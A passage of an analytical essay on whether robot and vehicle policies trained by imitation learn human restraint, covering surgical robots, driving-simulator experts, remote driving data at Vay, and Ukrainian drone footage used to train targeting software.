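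*HumynexSurg-1* (2026), a set of liposuction recordings, has the same gap. It records the position of the surgeon's free hand, which feels the tissue while the other hand works, but not what that hand feels. A more heavily instrumented version would add touch sensors.

More demonstrations can't make up for information that the sensors barely capture. For *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 160 demonstrations of a robot arm grasping a surgical thread and trained four types of policy on between 32 and 160 of them. Even when trained on all 160, each type reached too far or not far enough in 20% to 35% of its test runs. The researchers suspect that the cameras don't show the distance to a thin, faint thread well enough.

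Patient history is harder to recover from a log than force is. Nelson and colleagues point out that the right next action in a real operation is often unclear from a single image, because it depends on earlier events, the patient's history and the surgeon's preferences. A surgeon who knows that a patient takes blood thinners may stop to seal a small vessel that they would leave alone in someone else. The video shows only that similar vessels were treated differently. If the surgeon stops because an anaesthetist says that the patient's blood pressure is falling, a log without sound shows only that the surgeon stopped.

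Medical summaries and microphones could fill some of these gaps, but hospitals have to follow strict privacy rules when they record operations.

### A robot that clips and cuts

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a policy that carried out one stage of gallbladder removal on pig organs outside the animals' bodies. In this stage, the surgeon uses metal clips to close the duct and the artery that lead to the gallbladder, then cuts the duct and artery. The policy completed the stage on all eight specimens, none of which it had encountered before, without anyone taking the controls.

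The system consists of two networks. According to the summary *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a planner examines the five latest endoscope images every three seconds and chooses the next step, such as "grab gallbladder". It also decides whether the robot needs to correct itself and, if so, how. A second network turns the step or correction into about two seconds of movement. The planner chose the right step 97% of the time, correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, and picked the right correction from 18 types of movement 70% of the time.

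The training data came from about 17 hours of teleoperated work on 34 pig specimens. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later published the data, reporting about 20 hours and more than 18,000 short demonstrations. Of these, 5,155 were "recovery" demonstrations, in which the operator deliberately placed the instruments badly, for instance as if they had missed a grasp, and then showed how to recover.

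The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) reports the university's announcement that the robot can "make decisions on the fly". It can, but people made several of the most important decisions before it began or while it waited.

| Decision | Who settled it |
|---|---|
| Is the anatomy normal enough to go ahead? | The researchers, who excluded about 10% of the training specimens because the artery branched or crossed the duct |
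| Are the duct and artery clearly exposed? | People, who had already cleared away the surrounding tissue |
| What comes next, and how many clips does each tube need? | The researchers, who fixed an order of 17 steps |
| Is the right tool loaded? | People, who loaded clips and swapped tools while the robot paused |
| Has the robot missed its target, and how should it move? | The policy |

The excluded specimens are the ones most likely to make a surgeon slow down. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* restates an argument by Moulton's group that routine skill is inadequate for dealing with an anatomical anomaly found during an operation. Excluding such specimens was sensible for a first experiment, but the researchers thereby declined about a tenth of the cases, and the policy has no recordings of those refusals.

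During recording, operators placed the scissors around a tube many times without closing them, and cut only on the last repetition, so that they could reuse each specimen. Hansen and colleagues then edited the recorded jaw angle so that it continued smoothly to the fully closed position. The operators had stopped short to save tissue, so the editing probably removed no medical judgement, but much of what the policy learned about the moment of cutting came from a formula. The operators were two research assistants trained by a surgical resident, although The Robot Report's article suggests that they were surgeons.

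The corrections did give the policy one useful kind of restraint. A video on *SRT-H*'s project page shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once, and the planner redirecting it to one before it closes. This is good evidence that policies can learn to abandon a bad approach if engineers collect and label examples. But the corrections the team describes are all movements, such as bringing a gripper closer, while a surgeon's correction might also be to stop and open the abdomen.

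In another test, the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, and the policy kept working, which was correct because nothing was bleeding. But a policy that ignores blood altogether would also pass this test, just like one that can tell dye from a dangerous bleed. Eight successes in eight attempts is also a small sample, statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 63%.

### Removing a rabbit's appendix

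In September 2026, Yee, Oh and colleagues in Seoul reported in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* that they had trained a policy to remove the appendix from live rabbits with two robot arms. The task included the final cut, made with electric current.

Their demonstrations came from a surgeon using ordinary hand-held instruments, not from teleoperation. Each instrument had a small device on its shaft that measured the instrument's angle, how far it had entered the body and how wide its jaws were open. A computer also recorded the endoscope video and the foot pedal that switches on the current. The result resembles a teleoperation log, but the surgeon could feel the tissue through the shaft, and the device did not measure force. Touch changed what operators demonstrated in the earlier button and peg experiments, so the surgeon may well have responded to resistance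 that the recording leaves out.

The team recorded 1,003 attempts on four live rabbits and kept 849, a total of 135 minutes. They dropped most of the others because sensor data was lost or the recording showed something other than the procedure. They do not appear to have removed pauses.

In most of these attempts, the surgeon only rehearsed the cut, pressing the pedal with the current off. Only the final attempt on each animal divided the appendix. The 849 demonstrations therefore contain hundreds of rehearsals and at most four real cuts, and the pedal signal looks the same in both. Pressing the pedal too early in a rehearsal does no harm, so the surgeon may have hesitated less than with the current on.

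The policy received the endoscope image and each instrument's rotation, tilt and depth. Yee and colleagues withheld the jaw opening so that the policy would have to rely on the image. When a policy had the jaw signal, it learned that closed jaws should keep closing, copying past actions as the driving policies did.

### Smaller errors and harder pushes

Before working on live animals, the team trained 31 versions of the policy on 533 attempts recorded with rabbit cadavers. They then compared the versions in a simulated reconstruction of the same scene, with 16 runs of 15 seconds for each version.

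The main safety measure concerned the trocar, the tube through which an instrument enters the abdomen and where its shaft should pivot. In the simulator, the shaft strayed from this pivot point when the policy pushed hard on tissue or drove the instrument into the floor, and a deviation of more than 10 millimetres ended the run as a violation. Trocar violations are therefore a rough measure of too little restraint in the use of force.

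One comparison varied how much of DINOv3, the policy's image-recognition network, could change during training. DINOv3 had already learned from a large collection of ordinary images. Engineers can "freeze" such a network or let training adjust some of its blocks of layers. In the table, a "full approach" means that the policy lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed the instrument's jaws on the tissue without a violation.

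| Adjustable blocks | Offline error | Runs with a trocar violation | Runs with a full approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

As the offline error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, violations rose from 1 of 16 runs to 11 of 16. In Cowling's experiments with the desktop arm, offline error had been a poor guide to success. Here, choosing the version with the lowest error would have selected the one that broke the limit most often.

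This is plausibly because a more adjustable network fits the recordings too closely and then performs worse when conditions differ from them. With 16 runs per version, the differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance, but the difference between the first and last rows is too large for that.

ResNet-18, a different kind of image network, also had a lower offline error than the frozen DINOv3 (0.145) but broke the limit in 88% of its runs. Without the team's usual correction for the sensors' different delays, offline error also improved, from 0.148 to 0.138, but successful lifts fell from 81% to 19% of runs.

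Choosing the policy with the fewest violations would again have favoured policies that do very little. GR00T-H, which Nelson and colleagues trained on their large collection, broke the limit in only 12% of runs but never closed its jaws on tissue. Yee and colleagues therefore chose the version that made the most full approaches, which had one adjustable block. It had more violations in simulation than the frozen version, but none in about 18 minutes of operating the real arms on a cadaver.

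### Who gave permission to proceed

The policy received only the last 0.2 seconds of images and positions, too little to determine how far the operation had progressed. Yee and colleagues divided the procedure into four phases: approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, and cutting. They trained another network, the phase predictor, to recognise the current phase from recent video. Because the phases always came in the same order, the predictor could not return to an earlier phase, even if it had predicted cutting too early.

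The predictor did badly. In the simulator, full approaches fell from 81% to 25% when the predictor supplied the phase instead of the simulator, which always gave the correct one. On the cadaver, the predictor typically reached the final phase, cutting, within 10.6 seconds and stayed there. With live rabbits, it agreed with the surgeon on 24.6% of the policy's control steps, about as often as a random guess among four phases would. Yee and colleagues attribute this low agreement to the endoscope they used that day, whose images looked different.

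The surgeon therefore chose each phase by pressing a key. The policy could ask for current, but the request had to pass five gates:

1. The policy's output for the current had to exceed a threshold.
2. The policy had to make the request twice in a row.
3. The jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed.
4. The electrosurgery system had to be armed.
5. A safety interlock under the operator's control had to allow it.

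Requiring two requests guards against a momentary error, and requiring closed jaws prevents the instrument from firing while open. But the automatic checks do not assess the tissue, so they would respond the same way if the jaws had closed on a loop of bowel instead of the appendix. Judging the tissue remained the job of the person who could withhold the current.

The team ran the policy once on each of four new rabbits. In three of them, it went from the first approach to the finished cut without the surgeon touching the instruments. These runs lasted 15 to 34 seconds, with the current on for three to five seconds in each. The jaws were closed at every recorded moment of cutting. The instruments never moved more than 0.84 millimetres from the pivot point, against a limit of 5 millimetres. They exceeded that limit that day only when a person was teleoperating the arms. All four rabbits survived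 the following week.

In the fourth rabbit, a program that monitors the robot's joint limits stopped the procedure before the policy could act. The left arm had started in an awkward position, and the stop was unrelated to the state of the appendix. The team finished the operation by hand.

The policy had learned the movements, and during the cutting phase it determined when to request current. The surgeon decided when to begin, when to start the next phase and whether to allow the cut. In two of the successful cases, the surgeon handed control to the policy even though two of the six starting measurements were outside the range of the demonstrations, which a strict automatic rule would have prevented.

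Each keypress told the policy which phase came next and allowed it to proceed. The surgeon had to identify the phase only because the phase predictor was faulty, so the keypresses may be limited evidence of the surgeon's judgement. A predictor trained on video from the right endoscope might recognise the four phases well, and the surgeon could then stop pressing keys. But it would replace only the surgeon's identification of the phase, not the permission to proceed. The experiment can't show how much that permission mattered, because in all three completed runs the surgeon let the policy go on to the cut.

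The team built some caution into their choice of the final policy. On recordings held out from training, they allowed a policy to switch on the current at the wrong moment in at most 5% of cases, but to fail to switch it on in up to 30%. The policy they used had error rates of 1.9% and 3.2%. An average prediction error would not distinguish cutting too soon from not cutting. However, the recordings were mostly rehearsals, so the test measured whether the policy pressed the pedal when the surgeon did, not whether cutting was safe.

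Surgeons who teach face a similar problem. *Operating from the Other Side of the Table* examines how they balance a patient's safety against a trainee's need to learn at moments that call for slowing down. A teaching surgeon can take the instrument and feel the tissue, but the surgeon in Seoul had no hand on the instruments while the policy was operating and had to judge the tissue mostly by eye.

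### What a safety filter can do

If a policy has not learned to hold back, engineers can try to add restraint from outside. A safety filter is a separate program that blocks or alters a policy's commands when they would break a stated limit. In *SSP*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (March 2026) built one for surgical robots. It keeps the tip of an instrument out of spherical or cylindrical "no-go zones", which might represent large blood vessels.

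For a sphere with centre $x_c$ and radius $r$, the filter calculates

$$b(x) = \lVert x - x_c\rVert^2 - r^2$$

where $x$ is the position of the instrument's tip. The value is positive outside the sphere and zero on its surface. The policy proposes a velocity, and the filter finds the closest velocity to it that satisfies

$$\dot b(x) \ge -\gamma\, b(x)$$

Here $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the instrument may approach. A tip heading straight for the centre from a distance $D$ can move at a speed of at most $\gamma(D^2 - r^2)/(2D)$. This limit slows the instrument as it nears the surface, as a careful surgeon would. With a radius of 40 millimetres and $\gamma$ equal to 5 per second, the limit is 45 millimetres a second at 10 millimetres from the surface, about 10 at 2 millimetres, and zero at the surface.

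The full version adds a margin for errors in its learned model of how the robot moves. It also keeps the robot near positions in the demonstrations, where that model is most reliable. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the robot starts outside the zone and the model's errors stay within the measured bounds.

Hu and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated tasks with three types of controller, one of them a diffusion policy trained by imitation. Without the filter, many controllers entered the zones in most of their runs. With it, they entered the zones in 10% of runs or less in 21 of the 24 combinations of task, zone and controller, and the highest rate was 18%. On a real robot, a policy trained by trial and error entered the zone in all test runs without the filter and in none with it.

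The filter's effect on task success varied. When the diffusion policy had to move a block from one peg to another around a sphere, it never did so safely without the filter but succeeded in 97% of runs with it. When the task was to pick up a needle near a cylinder, the filter cut collisions from 100% to 5%, but only 12% of runs ended in a safe success. The filter can prevent bad movements, but completing the task still depends on the policy.

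Unlike a person, a filter doesn't get tired, and it applies the same limit on every run. It could also limit force if the instrument had a suitable sensor. For the risks a filter can limit, it may not matter whether the policy learned any restraint from the log.

Someone has to draw the zones, and Hu and colleagues did it by hand, leaving automatic detection for future work. Their zones also stayed still, whereas organs move when a surgeon pulls on them or the patient breathes. In gallbladder surgery, the artery is off limits until the clips are on, and then the surgeon has to cut it. Engineers could write that as a rule about the order of events if a camera can confirm that the clips are in place.

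Identifying the anatomy is a harder problem. Surgeons sometimes mistake the main bile duct for the small duct they intend to cut. If the person or program that draws the zones makes the same mistake, the filter will protect the wrong duct and allow a cut to the main one.

Other judgements cannot be expressed as a boundary in space. A surgeon may have to decide whether inflamed tissue will hold a clip, whether a little bleeding is a warning, or whether a frail patient can stand another hour of anaesthesia. The answer may be to do a smaller operation or call a colleague, and a filter that only adjusts velocities can do neither. In one of Hu and colleagues' demonstrations, a robot cutting along a planned path on a model lung met a no-go zone, went around it and rejoined the path. A surgeon who found an unexpected vessel there might have reconsidered the cut.

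Some of what Moulton and colleagues observed would still be easy to program. If a scan shows something abnormal, or a step is always delicate, the team can set a point where the robot must stop and wait for the surgeon's approval. A clock can trigger the second time-out. Surprises are harder to program for, because something has to detect them first. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their policy cannot detect torn tissue, a broken instrument or a patient who moves.

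## Driving: a teacher made to act only on what the learner can see

In a driving simulator, the teacher can be a program. Researchers can remove part of a program's knowledge, whereas they can't make a surgeon forget a patient's history. They can then record the program driving again and retrain the same learner to measure how much that knowledge affects the learner's policy. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *LEAD*.

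### An expert that knew too much

The experiments used CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. Recording human drivers in a simulator is expensive, so researchers usually write a program, the expert, that reads the exact state of the simulated world. They train a policy, the student, to imitate the expert using only cameras and other sensors. This method is often called "learning by cheating".

The expert was PDM-Lite, which brakes when it predicts a collision from the exact positions and movements of everything around it. The student was TransFuser++, which receives camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. In earlier work, better experts had produced better students, but the students had since stopped improving while still performing well below their experts. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the experts had information that made them hard to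 imitate.

PDM-Lite, the teacher, reacted to road users whom the student's sensors could not detect. If it braked for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the student's training data paired braking with images of an apparently empty road. PDM-Lite also left small safety margins because it never had to estimate how fast anything was moving.

Suppose the expert has to turn across the path of an oncoming car 50 metres away, and the turn takes 4.5 seconds. The expert has the car's exact speed, 10 metres a second, and turns because the car will take 5 seconds to arrive. A student that copies this will also turn when it estimates the speed at 10 metres a second. If the true speed is 12, the car arrives after about 4.2 seconds and hits the student.

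Nguyen and colleagues changed the expert in six ways:

- It ignored road users outside the student's view, taking into account their size, the weather and the time of day.
- It responded only to traffic lights within the camera's field of view.
- It drove no faster than the speed limit or the typical speed of nearby cars, whichever was lower, because speed-limit signs were often out of the student's sight.
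- It braked near visible hazards instead of waiting until it predicted a collision.
- It slowed down when visibility was poor, such as at night or in heavy rain.
- When turning across oncoming traffic, it treated the other vehicles as larger than they were.

If the expert in the example added 10 metres to the front of the oncoming car, it would have only 4 seconds to make a 4.5-second turn, so it would wait.

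Ignoring hidden road users makes the expert less careful, but it also drives more slowly and leaves wider margins. The student now sees the expert take more care in conditions the student can recognise, such as darkness, rain or an approaching car, rather than brake for a particular pedestrian the student can't detect.

### What the student gained

The researchers recorded the revised expert on the same roads, collected the same amount of data as before and retrained the student without changing its design. They trained three students on each dataset, starting from different random numbers, and averaged the results.

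| Measure | Original expert | Revised expert |
|---|---|---|
| Student's driving score, Longest6 v2 | 22.51 ± 4.42 | 34.05 ± 1.50 |
| Student's driving score, Bench2Drive | 83.56 ± 0.32 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |
| Expert's own driving score, Longest6 v2 | 73 | 73 |
| Expert's own route completion, Longest6 v2 | 100% | 93% |
| Expert's own driving score, Bench2Drive | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| Expert's own runs completed without an infraction, Bench2Drive | 92.3% | 96.6% |

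The driving score for a route is the share of the route the car completes, multiplied by an infraction score. The infraction score starts at 1 and shrinks by some factor each time the car collides with something, runs a red light or breaks another rule. The results above are out of 100.

Because the penalties multiply, they weigh much more heavily on long routes. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres, while Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres. Suppose a car always finishes, commits an infraction once per kilometre on average, and has its score halved each time. If the infractions occur at random, its average score is

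$$100\,e^{-\lambda/2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the average number of infractions per route. That is about 37 on the long routes and 93 on the short ones. If the car then commits half as many infractions, its scores rise to about 61 and 96. The same improvement in driving can therefore produce a large gain on one benchmark and a small gain on the other, as happened here.

Nguyen and colleagues also counted infractions per 100 kilometres, including collisions, red-light violations and failures to stop at stop signs. Infractions generally became less common as the researchers reduced the differences between expert and student. Like the Grand Theft Auto results from Wang's group, these counts come from closed-loop tests. But the researchers compared the two experts only as a whole, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from hiding from the expert any road users the student couldn't see, and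 how much from the extra caution.

The expert's own results suggest that this caution had a drawback, because the expert completed less of the long routes. Its score on them stayed the same, so it probably committed fewer or milder infractions. A more cautious car may sometimes wait for a hazard that never clears, though Nguyen and colleagues do not say why the routes were unfinished. They do warn that the driving score can reward a car for stopping early, so a high score does not always show good judgement about when to stop. With the halving penalty, a car that stops halfway without an infraction scores 50, but one that finishes with two infractions scores 25.

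### The planned route and better sensors

The expert also had a detailed path to follow, while the student had only a single target point ahead. When that point was in the next lane, the student steered aggressively towards it and ignored the traffic, even in clear weather.

Nguyen and colleagues redesigned the network to process the target point together with the scene, which raised the Longest6 v2 score from 34.05 to 40.70. Also giving the student the previous and next target points raised the score to 42.13. Most of the total gain came from better use of information the student already had. The new student strayed from the route more often because it no longer swerved back towards the target point.

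Engineers can also narrow the gap by giving the student better sensors. In later tests with a larger dataset, a student with cameras alone scored 43 on Longest6 v2. Adding either lidar or radar raised the score to 52. Adding both, along with a larger image network, gave the best score of 62, still short of the expert's 73. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to distribution shift after the student leaves the route.

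### Why a human teacher is different

A programmer can safely make a simulated expert ignore a pedestrian with a few lines of code. A person driving a real car cannot choose not to hear a siren, and asking them to ignore it would be dangerous. The programmer can also look up which object made the expert brake, while human drivers may not know exactly what made them slow down.

Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach works with human demonstrations, and they did not test whether the expert's caution carries over to real roads. When they added simulated data to help train policies for real-world benchmarks, they kept the labels showing what was in each scene but left out the expert's driving, because its style differed from that of the human drivers in the real data. The policies improved slightly, for instance from 85.4 to 86.4 on the NAVSIM v1 benchmark, but they learned no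 caution from the expert.

Some of the changes would still be practical with human drivers. A company can tell its drivers to slow down in the rain and leave wider gaps at turns, and it can add a sensor for something they respond to, but removing what they already know is much harder.

### What a remote driver in Las Vegas sees and hears

Vay, a company founded in Berlin, rents out electric cars in Las Vegas. A remote driver brings the car to the customer, who drives it during the rental, and a remote driver takes it away afterward. According to Vay's *A unique approach to driverless mobility*, every remote-driving session produces data that the company uses to train its end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor readings directly into driving commands. Vay also collects training data from its customers.

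The remote drivers get much more information than video alone. Vay's *How we make remote driving possible* describes cameras covering all directions and an outside microphone connected to the driver's headset. The driver also has a map and turn-by-turn directions. Vay's description of its driving models mentions cameras, lidar and radar, but not sound. If the models receive no sound, a driver who pulls over for a siren before the ambulance is visible would create the same problem as the driver in the horn example.

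Other knowledge comes from outside the car. Hans, Walter and Ross, three safety specialists at Vay, explain in *Our remote driving-first approach* that drivers can ask an operations manager for guidance in extreme situations. Drivers also learn where the mobile network is weak, and may take extra care on those streets because they could lose the connection, which would not matter to a policy running inside the car. If the connection fails, the car slows down by itself and turns on its hazard lights. Engineers would have to label these automatic stops, or a policy might learn to stop on certain streets for no reason.

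Unlike ordinary drivers, the remote drivers also can't feel the car slowing down. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, surveyed 19 of Vay's drivers, and 11 described braking as a challenge. They mentioned the limited physical feedback and the difficulty of judging speed and distance. One experienced driver takes their foot off the accelerator a few metres before braking seems necessary.

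Video delay adds to the difficulty. Vay set a target of less than 200 milliseconds between camera and screen, and a car at 35 miles an hour travels about 3 metres in that time. A policy that copies an experienced driver's early braking would gain some extra margin, but one that copies a beginner's late braking would also brake late, even though its own sensors don't have this delay.

The driver's screen shows how strongly the car is slowing down, to help with braking, and marks the car's planned path with blue lines. Recordings of that screen would make poor training data because it shows what the driver is already doing, much like the brake light on the dashboard. Recording directly from the cameras would avoid this. Kieto (2026) reports a similar problem in a small simulator project, where route markers drawn for debugging were visible in the training images (*Imitation Learning for Autonomous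 Driving in CARLA*).

### What Vay records and what it has published

*Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) reports that Vay's cars record their position, speed and acceleration every second. Vay's researchers used video to classify drivers' mistakes, so the company also keeps video of at least some drives. Training an end-to-end model would require video matched with the driver's steering and pedal movements, but Vay has not described that dataset in detail.

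The drivers in these studies were recorded in daylight, without rain, snow or ice, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 miles an hour. The data therefore contains no examples of drivers slowing down for darkness or rain, two of the situations in which Nguyen and colleagues made their expert more careful. Vay's training programme includes night driving, so its wider collection may contain examples of drivers slowing down for darkness.

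Even in good conditions, some of a driver's judgement may depend on small details. In Vay's *How we train our Remote Drivers for safety*, Ole Hans, who manages operational safety at the company, says that driving in real traffic teaches people to "read subtle cues". A cue such as a pedestrian's glance might be lost when training images are shrunk.

Vay's autonomy is at an early stage. The company plans to automate routine driving, such as following a lane, while remote drivers supervise and handle difficult situations. It calls full autonomy the end goal. For now, Vay says a person actively drives every car in its service. *Waymo, Vay, and Zoox in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026), a blog post with footage from September 2026, likewise describes a Vay car as remotely guided. Vay has published no test showing whether a policy trained on its drivers' sessions holds back when the drivers would.

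Vay's published safety evidence concerns the drivers and the equipment. TÜV SÜD, a testing organisation, has endorsed the system's functional safety and cybersecurity, and the company's researchers have published several studies of driver performance. Vay's safety page gives no crash rate. The blog post *Vay deployment of tele driven cars* (2024) argued when the Las Vegas service began that calling remote driving safe is a strong claim that needs strong evidence.

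There is more evidence for Waymo, whose cars drive themselves. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside organisation, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. It counts only crashes that people would typically report to the police. Vay could publish the same kind of result once its cars drive themselves, though this one doesn't show how well a policy can learn from remote drivers.

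### Trucks that call for a driver

Kodiak, a Californian company, uses Vay's driving stations differently. Rogerson (2025) reports in *Vay enables remote control for Kodiak autonomous trucks* that Kodiak's trucks already drive with no one on board in the oil-producing Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. A remote driver with a commercial licence takes over in certain low-speed situations, such as when a police officer directs traffic by hand or a truck has to enter a freight yard.

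A Vay driver controls the car for the whole trip, including long stretches when almost nothing happens. Kodiak's remote drivers are needed mainly where the automated system has difficulty, so their sessions probably contain more judgement per minute. An officer's raised palm is also visible to the truck's cameras, and a policy could learn from enough examples to wait at that signal. Rogerson does not say whether Kodiak trains its system on these sessions.

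Kodiak's arrangement also requires deciding when to hand over to a person, which Vay's drivers don't normally demonstrate. Someone who drives the whole trip leaves no example of recognising that a situation is beyond them and calling for another driver. If Vay automates the routine parts of its trips, it will need its own rule for handing over. It could learn this rule from the moments when a supervisor takes control, but those show when a person stepped in, rather than when the car should have asked for help.

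### Stops that the law requires

Drivers sometimes don't show restraint even when the law requires it. A policy trained on their recordings learns what they did at a stop sign, which may be illegal. Vay's research provides some evidence of this, because its trainees drive with a safety driver in the car who can take over.

Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, analysed 183 interventions for which the trainee was responsible, recorded during 14,292 kilometres of driving by 25 trainees. In 35 cases, the trainee braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light. In another 14, the light changed as the car approached, and the trainee made the wrong decision or responded too slowly. In the largest group, 69 cases, the trainee did not respond in time to other road users or obstacles, mostly at junctions. Hans and Adamy classify the trainees in this group as "impatient".

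Trainees with less than 200 kilometres of remote-driving experience accounted for 27 of the 35 late-braking cases, 13 of them at stop signs. In 25 of the 27, the trainee noticed the sign or light and called it out, as Vay's procedure requires, but did not brake enough. These trainees intended to stop, and for the right reason, so their mistake was in controlling the car. A recording of the car's speed would show only that it approached too fast. Engineers could learn from the spoken warning that the approach was a mistake, but only if they keep the audio and match it to the driving data.

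As with novice robot operators, slowness was not a reliable sign of care. These trainees averaged 11 miles an hour, compared with about 14 for more experienced ones.

If Vay really uses every session for training, it has to remove or correct these approaches, but there may not be much bad data. Among trainees with between 200 and 800 kilometres of experience, late braking for a sign or light at more than 6 miles an hour led to an intervention once every 1,270 kilometres, compared with once every 165 for beginners. Safety drivers are supposed to step in when a trainee breaks a traffic rule, so the improvement suggests that trainees soon learn to stop as the law requires. Hans and Adamy caution that they can't tell how many of the mistakes would have become dangerous.

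None of this shows how Vay's customers behave at stop signs. They can feel the brakes but have no trainer beside them, and some may slow to walking pace and roll through. Vay has not published how often they stop completely, so it is unknown whether a policy trained on their recordings would learn to roll through stop signs.

Answering it would require video or more than one speed reading per second. Suppose a car brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, stops for an instant and pulls away at 2 metres per second squared. If the stop falls between two readings, the lowest recorded speed can be as high as 1.1 metres per second, or 2.5 miles an hour. A car that rolled through at that speed without stopping could produce the same readings.

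A policy's average error may not reveal missing stops either. In Kieto's simulator project, the teacher was an automated driver, and only 2% of the training examples contained any braking. The released policy's average braking error was 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a policy that never braked would have had an error of at most about 0.02. Kieto's policy drove for hours without a collision, but it was alone on the road, so it never had to brake for anyone.

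## Drones: combat footage and the strikes that were not made

The crew of an armed drone can hold back by watching a target without striking it, whereas a remote driver holds back by stopping the car. The video of the drone's flight may look like any other. Since 2022, Ukrainian crews have recorded vast amounts of video while fighting Russia's invasion, and Ukraine now lets companies train software on some of it.

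Most of this training does not seem to copy anyone's decisions. Cloning needs a record of the operator's commands, but the published descriptions of the Ukrainian collections mention only video, other sensor readings and labels. The software can still lack the crews' restraint, because nobody set out to teach it.

### From a commander's screen to a training set

OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, began in 2022 as a way to show commanders video from all nearby drone crews on one screen. Its team later realised the video was worth keeping as a record of the war. Hunder (2024), in *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, reported that OCHI served more than 15,000 crews and had collected two million hours of video, with five or six terabytes arriving every day. The totals come from OCHI's founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev.

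Avengers is a separate system that belongs to the defence ministry. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million still images with the objects in them marked and named. Most come from DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to share information about the battlefield. A detection system trained on these images processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets, by the ministry's count.

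The two collections are easy to confuse. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) says the portal that Ukraine opened to its allies in March 2026 has two million hours of footage, the figure Dmitriev gave for OCHI. The ministry counts frames, and 5 million frames would last only about 46 hours at 30 frames a second. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, as saying that the annotated frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights. If he meant the same collection, each flight contributed at most about 500 frames on average, or 17 seconds of continuous video. That is enough to teach a model what a tank looks like, but it could hardly show a crew watching a farmhouse for 20 minutes and then deciding not to strike it. The unlabelled source video may well include such flights.

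Britain signed an agreement on access to Avengers Labs on 24 August 2026. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes data from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform (Livingstone, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, 2026). Ukraine anonymises the data, delays its release and does not let the companies download it. A British engineer studying called-off strikes would therefore probably depend on labels the Ukrainians had already added.

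The fourth figure comes from Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling firm in Virginia, which announced a collection of Ukrainian drone footage in June 2026. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, says in DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) that the collection holds more than half a million hours. Kant did not disclose where the footage came from, so it may overlap with the other collections, and adding the totals together could count some footage twice.

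### Three uses of the same video

The best-documented use of the footage is training models to find and name what is in the picture, such as a tank, a soldier or another drone. The targets on the ministry's list are things to recognise, and Enabled Intelligence's labels cover aerial objects, types of vehicle and activity on the ground. According to The Record, the Avengers data is used to train models to recognise and classify objects. In a British trial, soldiers supplied the pictures themselves, which one drone pilot called "a mammoth task" in the British Army's *Strength in swarms*.

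In the second use, the operator picks a target and the drone follows it, correcting its own course during the last part of the flight. The ministry names this as one of the two most common uses of models trained on the Avengers data. Hunder reported in 2024 that thousands of drones were already flying themselves into targets.

Deciding whether to strike is different from both. In the ministry's other common scenario, a machine enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry does not explain that phrase, which presumably refers to rules people set before the flight rather than anything a model learned from watching crews.

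The evidence that drones already make this decision is thin and partly contradictory. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found no fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield and said that people still decided when to attack. But UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* repeats an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, of ten drones that flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut around 2024 with no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Crews who inspected the area afterwards found that the drones had hit a truck and a couple of soldiers. The same article says the ministry's current rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target.

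| Use | What the software does | Who decides to strike | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Finds and names objects in video | The crew | The ministry and Enabled Intelligence both describe it |
| Following | Keeps the drone on course for a chosen target | The crew, earlier in the flight | The ministry describes it as common |
| Deciding | Finds a target and acts on it | Rules set before the flight | The ministry describes the scenario, and one engineer reports a strike |

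Some systems fall between the first and third rows because they also recommend what to do. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that the software detects a target and recommends attacking it, while the operator decides. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, that Britain is considering using the data for "decision support" as well as for identifying targets. Dmitriev hoped that OCHI's archive would teach AI models combat tactics, which would be closer to cloning what crews do. None of these accounts describes a model trained to copy crews' decisions to strike or hold back.

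### A better detector is not a more careful one

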